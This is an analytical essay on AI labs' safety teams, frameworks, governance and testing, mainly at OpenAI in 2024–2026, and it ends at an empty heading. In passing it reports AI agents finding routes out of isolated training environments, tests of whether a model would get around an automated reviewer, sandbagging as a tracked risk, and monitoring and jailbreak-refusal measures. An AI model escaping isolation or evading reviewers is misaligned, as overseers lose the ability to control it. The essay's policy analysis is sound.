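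In practice, Superalignment got its computing power from the ordinary company budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned this team down. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, Altman returned, and Sutskever stopped working at the company. Another said the problems started earlier. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one.

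Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team, which had numbered about 25, to other work. Fortune (2024) quoted Sutskever as confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", but Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They put more weight on rigorously testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe.

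The pledge is poor evidence of why OpenAI paid for alignment work, since a company could have made it out of fear of disaster or a wish for good publicity. The refused requests are better evidence, because they suggest that when computing power was scarce, OpenAI's leaders put other work ahead of long-term alignment research, however important they thought it was. The refusals also show how little a separate team can do without an ally at the top. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win the argument over computing power.

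### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which worked on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. When he resigned in October 2024, OpenAI moved the team's members to other teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

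OpenAI had created the Mission Alignment team a month earlier, under Joshua Achiam. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Achiam left the company that July.

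According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI formed the Mission Alignment team to help explain its mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and to check that the company's internal operations fitted that mission. The Superalignment team, by contrast, ran experiments on controlling powerful models. Some coverage still treats Mission Alignment as Superalignment's successor, which makes its closure sound like a second retreat from the same research. The closure may have removed a useful internal critic, but it probably reduced OpenAI's technical alignment work very little.

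### Safety moves into research

The larger change in 2026 was to Safety Systems, the organisation that prepares models for release. Johannes Heidecke had run it since 2024, when he succeeded Lilian Weng. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who reports to Chen, had been head of alignment and became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, according to WIRED. By August OpenAI was calling Jain "our head of safety".

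Chen gave two reasons. OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which increased the demands on safety staff. He also wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", as quoted in TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. This is a reasonable aim, because a final check before launch often comes too late to change how a model learned to behave.

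*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical newsletter article, argues that the reporting lines matter more than the number of safety leaders who have left. Chen is responsible for building new models, and the people who might ask him to wait now work for him. That worry is fair, but the July merger may not have created the problem. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* relays an earlier report by The Information that Altman had already stopped overseeing safety and security directly, giving safety to Chen and security to Brockman. If so, safety stopped reporting directly to the chief executive in the spring. The July merger added a manager between safety and Chen, and tied safety more closely to alignment research.

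### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could help cause catastrophes, for example by designing biological weapons or attacking computer networks. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023. That December OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which gave the team a formal role alongside the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

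In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told reporters that it had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for repeating the report and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) included OpenAI's denial but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division of duties by subject.

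Both accounts could be accurate, because they may be using "disband" differently. OpenAI clearly disbanded Superalignment, since the team's leaders had gone and the company told everyone else that the team was finished. At Preparedness, the work continues and nobody appears to have lost a job, so OpenAI didn't disband that team if disbanding means that the work stops or the staff leave.

A more useful test is whether somebody still has the main job of judging all these dangers together. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the duties were to work out how models could cause harm, test for dangerous abilities, set risk thresholds, and decide when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release. If one person still does this with a staff of specialists, OpenAI has only changed who is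 in charge. Splitting the work among subject leaders would break up the team in the most important sense, because some dangers cross subjects. A model that can both break into computers and improve its successors may be harder to contain than a model that can do only one.

The subject leaders share a manager, Jain, and the Safety Advisory Group still exists, so TNW went a little too far when it wrote that no single team now has the whole picture. But Jain also runs the rest of Safety Systems. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 listed the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness separately among the people who could propose changes to it. OpenAI promises to publish material updates to the framework with its reasons, so a future version could show whether the company still has a separate head of preparedness.

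On 7 August, after the reported break-up, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). So someone at the company could still make an unwelcome judgement and have it acted on. But the judgement concerned only cybersecurity, where dividing the work by subject should do the least damage, and OpenAI did not say who made it.

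The old arrangement had not been very stable. OpenAI reassigned Mądry in 2024, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, and a later head of preparedness stepped down in April 2025. Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and lasted about five months before moving to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI seems to have kept the work and the staff but removed the one manager whose whole job was to bring the findings together. That is a loss, though it falls short of abandoning preparedness.

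### The case for one team and the case for many

People who favour a concentrated team want one owner who sees the whole risk and can object to a launch without contradicting the manager in charge of it. Regulators and staff then know whom to ask if something goes wrong. A team with its own budget can also work on problems that won't affect the next product, which a manager with a launch date has little reason to fund.

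Leike is the best-known critic of how OpenAI treats this work, and in 2026 he told the Financial Times that the company was still neglecting safety in favour of shiny products. His own experience suggests that creating a separate team isn't enough. Superalignment had a famous leader and a public promise of resources, but couldn't get the computing power it wanted. A separate team also needs a budget that other executives can't easily refuse. Leike now works for Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, but he made the same complaint before he joined it.

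Brockman defended integration in remarks reported by CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, saying that OpenAI's technical advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the 2026 changes would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. Analysts who sit beside the engineers can learn about a problem while it is still easy to fix. The people on a central team may not know the model well, and their warnings can end up filed and ignored. The Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence for keeping a separate team, because Preparedness still had its own head when it happened.

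The obvious weakness of integration is that the specialist's boss usually wants to ship the model. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic in October 2026 that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes him as objecting to a culture in which rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, and as wanting the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

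Robinson and Chen seem to agree that the pace has increased. Chen concluded that safety staff should work more closely with the people building models, while Robinson thought the pace was the problem. If Robinson is right, reorganising teams won't help much, because a specialist with three days to assess a model will rush the job in any department. Integration makes most sense for correcting behaviour that shows up during training. Long-term research and decisions about whether to stop are safer with someone whose manager isn't responsible for the launch date.

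### What the departures show

Kahn counted at least six safety researchers, besides Leike and Sutskever, who left OpenAI in the months before Superalignment closed. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, and Weng left OpenAI that November. Field reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* (2026) that Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should respond to users in mental distress, also went to Anthropic. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August 2026 after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

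In TNW's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*, Brockman says every departure from OpenAI gets unusual scrutiny because the company is so prominent. He has a point. By Business Insider's count, twelve executives left in roughly the first eight months of 2026, and several ran commercial operations. Without comparable figures for other labs, it is hard to say whether OpenAI loses safety staff unusually fast. The reasons people give are more informative than the total, and Leike, Kokotajlo and Robinson all publicly blamed how the company handled safety.

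Until 2024, departing employees also had a strong reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was fixing its paperwork. Silence from people who left before then therefore isn't good evidence that they were satisfied.

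These moves give some support to the idea that labs fund safety work to recruit researchers. Leike, Schulman and Vallone could all do similar work elsewhere, and Improve the News' *Former OpenAI Safety Lead Joins Rival Startup* presents Leike's move as part of a wider movement of researchers to companies they considered more careful. OpenAI nonetheless kept reorganising its safety teams after the three left.

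### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Leike took charge of a new alignment team at Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic also has teams that study what happens inside a model (Interpretability), test for dangerous abilities (the Frontier Red Team) and work against misuse (Safeguards). In January 2024 it announced an unusual addition, an Alignment Stress-Testing team under the researcher Evan Hubinger, to look for ways Anthropic's own alignment methods and evaluations could fail. The team acts as an internal critic, running experiments rather than reviewing other people's reports.

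Anthropic created the executive post of Responsible Scaling Officer to provide central oversight of how the company follows its safety framework. In October 2024 it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He was senior enough to prevail in internal disagreements, but he also helped lead the research he had to judge. Critics see a similar conflict in Chen's position at OpenAI, and having more separately named alignment teams doesn't remove it.

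Google DeepMind puts long-term research and product work under one manager. In August 2024, its researchers described an AI Safety and Alignment organisation led by Anca Dragan. It had several parts, including one that studied the alignment of future AGI and tested current models for dangerous abilities. Another, Gemini Safety, did the safety training for models that Google was about to sell. A researcher who found a better training method could therefore pass it to colleagues under the same manager, without having a job that depended on the next launch.

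The researchers reported that the AGI group grew by 39% in 2023 and a further 37% by August 2024, nearly doubling overall. They gave no starting headcount, so its size can't be compared with Superalignment's, which was about 25. Committees handle review at Google DeepMind. A Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, checks projects against Google's AI principles, and co-founder Shane Legg leads a second council on extreme risks from AGI. Having an operating executive as co-chair makes the first council's review somewhat independent of research, but not of the business.

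Other companies have also moved specialists to product teams or laid them off. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and sent most of its members to the group building generative AI products. In March 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped designers apply the company's principles, but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules. xAI, now SpaceXAI, planned in its 2025 risk policy to make particular employees responsible for particular risks, much as OpenAI now divides preparedness by subject. DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments in December 2024, which included having people in charge of managing safety risks. Such a commitment doesn't settle how senior those people are or whether they can stop anything.

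### Boards and trusts

Safety staff at every lab ultimately work for the chief executive, so some labs have added a body above management. OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after Superalignment closed. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first four members, according to OpenAI (2024), so he was helping to oversee his own work. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 OpenAI made it independent, with Kolter as chair and Altman no longer a member. OpenAI also gave the committee, together with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

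In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) reported that under the 2025 restructuring Kolter has no seat on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and see the safety information it receives. These rights matter because a committee that hears only from the executives it supervises may not learn what to ask. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff.

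Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, brings technical knowledge to the committee. He also advises CAISI, where the OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything else concerning OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, while stressing that these were rough personal estimates. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. Appointing someone who says this in public is some evidence that OpenAI wanted real scrutiny, although one member can't delay a model alone.

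Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that five trustees with no financial stake in the company would gradually gain the right to choose a majority of its directors. Christiano was one of the first five. The trustees' influence comes from being able to replace directors who neglect the company's mission, not from approving individual models. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar power over OpenAI's directors, but most of the Foundation's own directors also sit on OpenAI's board, while Anthropic's original trustees were outsiders.

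The Trust has its own weakness, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Replacing directors is also slow. If Anthropic's management wanted to release a dangerous model next week, the trustees could complain but would have to rely on the current directors to stop it.

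## Safety frameworks and who can stop a model

Directors and trustees can step in only if they learn in time that a model is dangerous, and a company with a launch date has many reasons to conclude that it's safe. Labs therefore try to set rules before they have a particular model to assess. A safety framework is a lab's written policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, and when work must stop. If a model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability, which labs call a capability threshold, the lab commits to having certain safeguards in place before it takes the next step.

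A lab might promise, for example, not to give customers a model that can talk a chemistry student through making a nerve agent until it has good evidence that the model will refuse to. This promise is easy to make but harder to keep once a model crosses the threshold, because that is also when the model is most valuable and a delay hurts the lab most. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three labs' policies, describes conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fall short, and notes that labs may update the policies as they learn more. Allowing updates is sensible in a young field, but it also lets a lab rewrite a promise it finds too hard to keep.

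### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The current version of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The first step is to decide which dangers to track. OpenAI sets the bar at "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely hurt, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability if there is a plausible route from it to severe harm, if tests can measure it, if the danger is new compared with the tools of 2021, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. Three areas qualify, each with two thresholds:

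| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
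| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, which is one that makes an existing danger considerably worse. A Critical model creates a danger without precedent, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. OpenAI studies some other abilities, such as deliberately underperforming in tests or helping with nuclear weapons, only as "research categories" without their own thresholds. The 2025 version removed persuasion altogether and left political manipulation to the company's product rules.

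In the second step, testers try to measure how much an attacker could get from the model, so they use a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best available tools. They run automated tests first, with preset scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. Experts can then investigate further. OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound because someone may later find a way to get more out of the same model.

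The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. If the group decides the model has crossed a threshold, it also reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, and the risk that remains. On the risk of misuse, OpenAI can argue that users can't get the dangerous help, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. On the risk of misalignment, it can argue that the model can't act alone, has good values, follows instructions, is under effective oversight, or lacks the access to do damage.

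The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone they designate makes the decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without it. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's safety committee can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

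The thresholds are fairly specific, but the standard for safeguards isn't. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI gives examples of suitable protections and tests without saying what score would be good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High standard "super vague", which seems right. OpenAI does require a pass mark for each safeguard, but it chooses the mark while preparing a deployment, when it already has a model to release.

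### How OpenAI classified Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level.

A model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to produce, without help, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is to invent a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, when the user has specified only the aim. For example, a model might meet the second condition if someone told it to shut down a well-defended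 company's payments and it found a new way in and carried out the attack itself.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because a model may have seen the answers to a public test during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. These flaws had become public only between June and August. Astra took control of the target much more often than Sol did and needed far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

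In a separate assessment, experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. OpenAI decided that all this evidence together put Astra over the threshold.

These examples don't strictly prove the first condition, which requires flaws of all severity levels in *many* critical systems. OpenAI appears to have reasoned that a model able to break into a few of the hardest targets could probably break into many others. It was right to err on the side of caution, since waiting for a complete demonstration would have left the model under weaker controls.

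The classification changed work inside the lab from 7 August, before OpenAI was sure of it. OpenAI isolated testing environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of the weights. It also monitored all use of Astra with tools, through a system it described on 18 August. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

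It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own framework. For a Critical model, the rule is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some work and continued the rest under stricter controls, and it could fairly argue that those controls were the specified safeguards. But in 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it didn't manage that. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the planned revision on 18 August, when Astra was already under suspicion, so OpenAI was still writing the standard while trying to meet it.

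The case for release had to cover both criminals using Astra and Astra itself taking unauthorised action. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also used classifiers to detect abuse, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and initially gave the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

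Refusals improved a lot, with the share of requests that got through falling from 41% to 8.5%, but they would still be a poor defence on their own. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but attackers do try again, and the classifiers and account checks have to stop those who get past the refusals.

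To address the risk of unauthorised action, OpenAI cited Astra's clean record in the test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. The September post gives Sol's failure rate on that test as 56%, a little above the 48% that OpenAI has given elsewhere. In another test, Astra never tried to exploit a badly configured setting that would have let it get around an automated reviewer's rejection of one of its actions. OpenAI judged that the safeguards were sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first raising the alarm. It published much of the evidence but did not say what test result would have led it to withhold the model.

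### The frameworks at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic made a stronger promise in its original policy than it does now. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Frameworks of this kind later became a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, explaining that more than two years of experience had taught it about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits (Anthropic, 2026).

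The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth applies when AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress.

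For models past the fourth threshold, Anthropic recommends that every lab show that even the best-resourced governments couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on how to reach that level of security. It says it will try to bring the industry up to the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so hacking ability like Astra's wouldn't by itself put a model past any of its thresholds.

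Anthropic publishes its main safety document, the Risk Report, every three to six months rather than with each release. The report covers all public models and some internal ones, and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly approve each report and decide whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees see the report without redactions, which makes it harder for executives to hide a bad result.

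Anthropic must also commission an outside review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The Trust approves the reviewers and can ask for a review at other times. These provisions for outside checking are better than those in OpenAI's framework, which promises third-party testing only when OpenAI thinks it is warranted and suitable testers are available.

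Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels and alert thresholds, which are test results that warn that a model may be close to one of those levels. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes the rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review and approve a response plan. The rule names three councils, joined by "and/or", so it isn't clear which of them must agree or which prevails if they disagree. A September 2025 revision added safety reviews for some large internal deployments, since a model that can automate AI research could be dangerous before any customer uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic are clearer about who makes the final decision, but at both companies it is management, which also wants to sell the model.

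### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then find that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment". It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and support that claim with information.

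There is a reasonable case for such a clause. Suppose another lab publishes the weights of a model that will write an exploit for anyone who asks. Criminals can download it, so OpenAI's refusals prevent fewer attacks while still hindering people who are trying to find and fix flaws in their own software. An unconditional promise might not hold either, because a company losing customers could quietly reinterpret its rules. The clause at least requires the company to announce the change.

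But each lab would judge the effect of its own decision separately. If loosening safeguards at each of five labs raised the overall risk by 2%, no lab might consider its own increase meaningful, yet together they would raise the risk by about 10%. The requirement to remain more protective than the other developer doesn't help much, because every other lab can loosen its safeguards until they are only slightly stronger than those of the least careful lab. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

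Rivals can also influence the decision less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require a separate announcement if this changes the outcome.

The argument for matching a rival is much stronger for misuse than for misalignment. A criminal who already has one unguarded model gains little from a second. But if a lab's own model escapes its controls, the damage is no smaller because a competitor's model might have escaped too, and two uncontrolled models are probably worse than one. OpenAI's clause should distinguish between misuse and misalignment, but it covers all safeguards in a capability area.

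Anthropic instead lists situations in which it will be more careful. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their level of protection, delaying if necessary. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

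The list leaves out a close race against a careless rival, which is where *Racing to the Precipice* predicts the least safety. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations it hasn't listed, but it doesn't promise to. Its promise about having a lead closely fits the paper's model, in which the leader takes only the precautions its lead allows. With the top models as close as they were in September 2026, that promise would seldom apply.

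Anthropic argues that if a careful lab stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admits that the situation hasn't arisen yet. If it does, and comparisons with rivals play a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must publish an analysis of the competition, describe what it has done to encourage regulation, and get explicit approval from both the board and the Trust. That gives the trustees a say in a particular decision, which they don't normally have, and makes the exception harder to use than OpenAI's.

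A lab might make conditional promises like these because it wants its rivals to slow down, or because it wants a way out of an expensive commitment. The first time a lab actually uses a competitor clause should be better evidence of its motive. OpenAI didn't invoke its own clause when it announced Astra's classification and release, and argued instead that its safeguards were sufficient on their own.

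### Safety cases and OpenAI's review gates

Thresholds help a lab decide when to worry about a model, but they don't establish that going ahead is safe. Other industries use safety cases to do that. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage labs to produce and share safety cases, and to consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

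A safety case for a training run might start with the claim that the model won't attack anything outside the lab. Three further claims could support it: the model is unlikely to try, isolation will stop it if it does, and monitors will catch it if isolation fails. Each needs evidence, such as the results of staff trying to break out of the isolated environment. Each also rests on assumptions, for example that no internal service offers a route to the internet. OpenAI's agents found such routes in July and September 2026. Writing the assumption down would have let a reviewer challenge it, but someone would still have had to think of those two routes.

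Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

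According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's proposal requires another member of staff to look for holes in a training run's safety case and write a dissenting report with an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The executive responsible for the run is also held accountable for the safety case in performance reviews. OpenAI was still introducing these rules when it published them.

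At OpenAI, the power to stop a model therefore depends on what the company is about to do with it:

| Next step | What OpenAI requires | What or who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a frontier reinforcement learning run | Safety documentation and a dissenting report | Any senior reviewer, or an unanswered alert |
| Let staff use the model | Alignment evaluations and a safety review | A failed evaluation |
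| Release it to the public | A Capabilities Report and, above a threshold, a Safeguards Report | The chief executive or a delegate, or the board |

The veto over training is a real change, because the Safety Advisory Group cannot veto a release. However, only senior executives hold it, and using it could require the head of safety to stop a project that the chief research officer wants. The automatic pause may prove more dependable, since it takes effect without anyone needing the courage to order it.

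OpenAI has since added more automatic stops. 日本時事新聞 reports that training halts if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) says the company now monitors all internal use of models with tools, after the July break-in showed that isolation alone couldn't contain them.

Even a well-organised safety case can be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists mistakes that reviewers should look for, such as ignoring unwelcome findings, assuming that attackers won't try simple tricks, and treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The last mistake is especially tempting when a model, like Astra, commits no violations in alignment tests. The Forum also warns that reviewers see how a system is meant to work, which may differ from how it works under stress.

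### Grading the frameworks

The best-known comparison of labs' safety practices is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute collects public documents and surveys the companies, and a panel of outside experts uses this evidence to grade each company in six areas, including safety frameworks. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI an overall C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received grades around D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

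The grades are useful for comparing how much labs have promised and disclosed, but less so for predicting whether a lab will keep a promise, because experts working from documents can't easily see what happens when a launch date is at stake. The overall grades also cover subjects besides frameworks, such as harm from current products and whistleblower protection. The December edition came out before Anthropic dropped its original commitment to pause and before OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold to a real model.

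## What safety work costs in speed, computing power and revenue

Whether a lab keeps a promise to stop depends partly on how much it would lose by stopping. Safety cost is the time, computing power, revenue or usefulness that a lab gives up for a safeguard. Labs publish few figures for it, and those figures measure different things.

Delay is the most visible drawback of safety work. A lab may release a model or start a training run later because someone wanted another test or a more secure facility first. Monitoring, evaluations and alignment research also take computing power that the lab could otherwise use to train models or serve customers. Safeguards can make the product less useful, for instance when a model refuses a harmless request. The lab loses sales if any of this leads customers to buy less or switch to a rival.

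Adding up the losses in speed, computing power and revenue would count some of them twice. If a lab with a fixed number of chips moves a tenth of them to monitoring, its next model takes longer to train, and it may lose customers to a rival that finishes first. These are all the same loss at different stages. A fair estimate also has to subtract what the lab would have lost without the safeguard, such as the cost of cleaning up after a break-in. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. This is narrower than the cost of safety work, which also includes security, testing and protection against misuse.

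### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its models for dangers. Eight people familiar with the work told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. OpenAI was now hurrying to release o3, a more capable model, to keep up with Google, Meta and xAI. One tester thought that this was the time to be "more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

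OpenAI answered that automated tests had made evaluation quicker. Johannes Heidecke, who then ran Safety Systems, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The answer is partly fair. A program can ask a model thousands of preset questions overnight, and when OpenAI tested GPT-4 it had no serious rival to keep up with. But automation speeds up only the tests somebody has already written. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months, so a tester with a week would presumably have missed them. The people who complained were anonymous, but OpenAI defended the shorter testing periods and didn't deny them.

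Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* took the report as support for what Leike had said when he resigned. Both complaints concern the same priorities, but a lab could fix one problem without fixing the other, because Leike's team lacked computing power for long-term research and the testers in 2025 lacked time.

Safety documents also lagged behind product releases. In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, about three weeks before it published the system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks before publishing a safety report. A late document doesn't prove that the testing was late, but it means outsiders can't object to a bad result before launch.

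### The Hugging Face break-in

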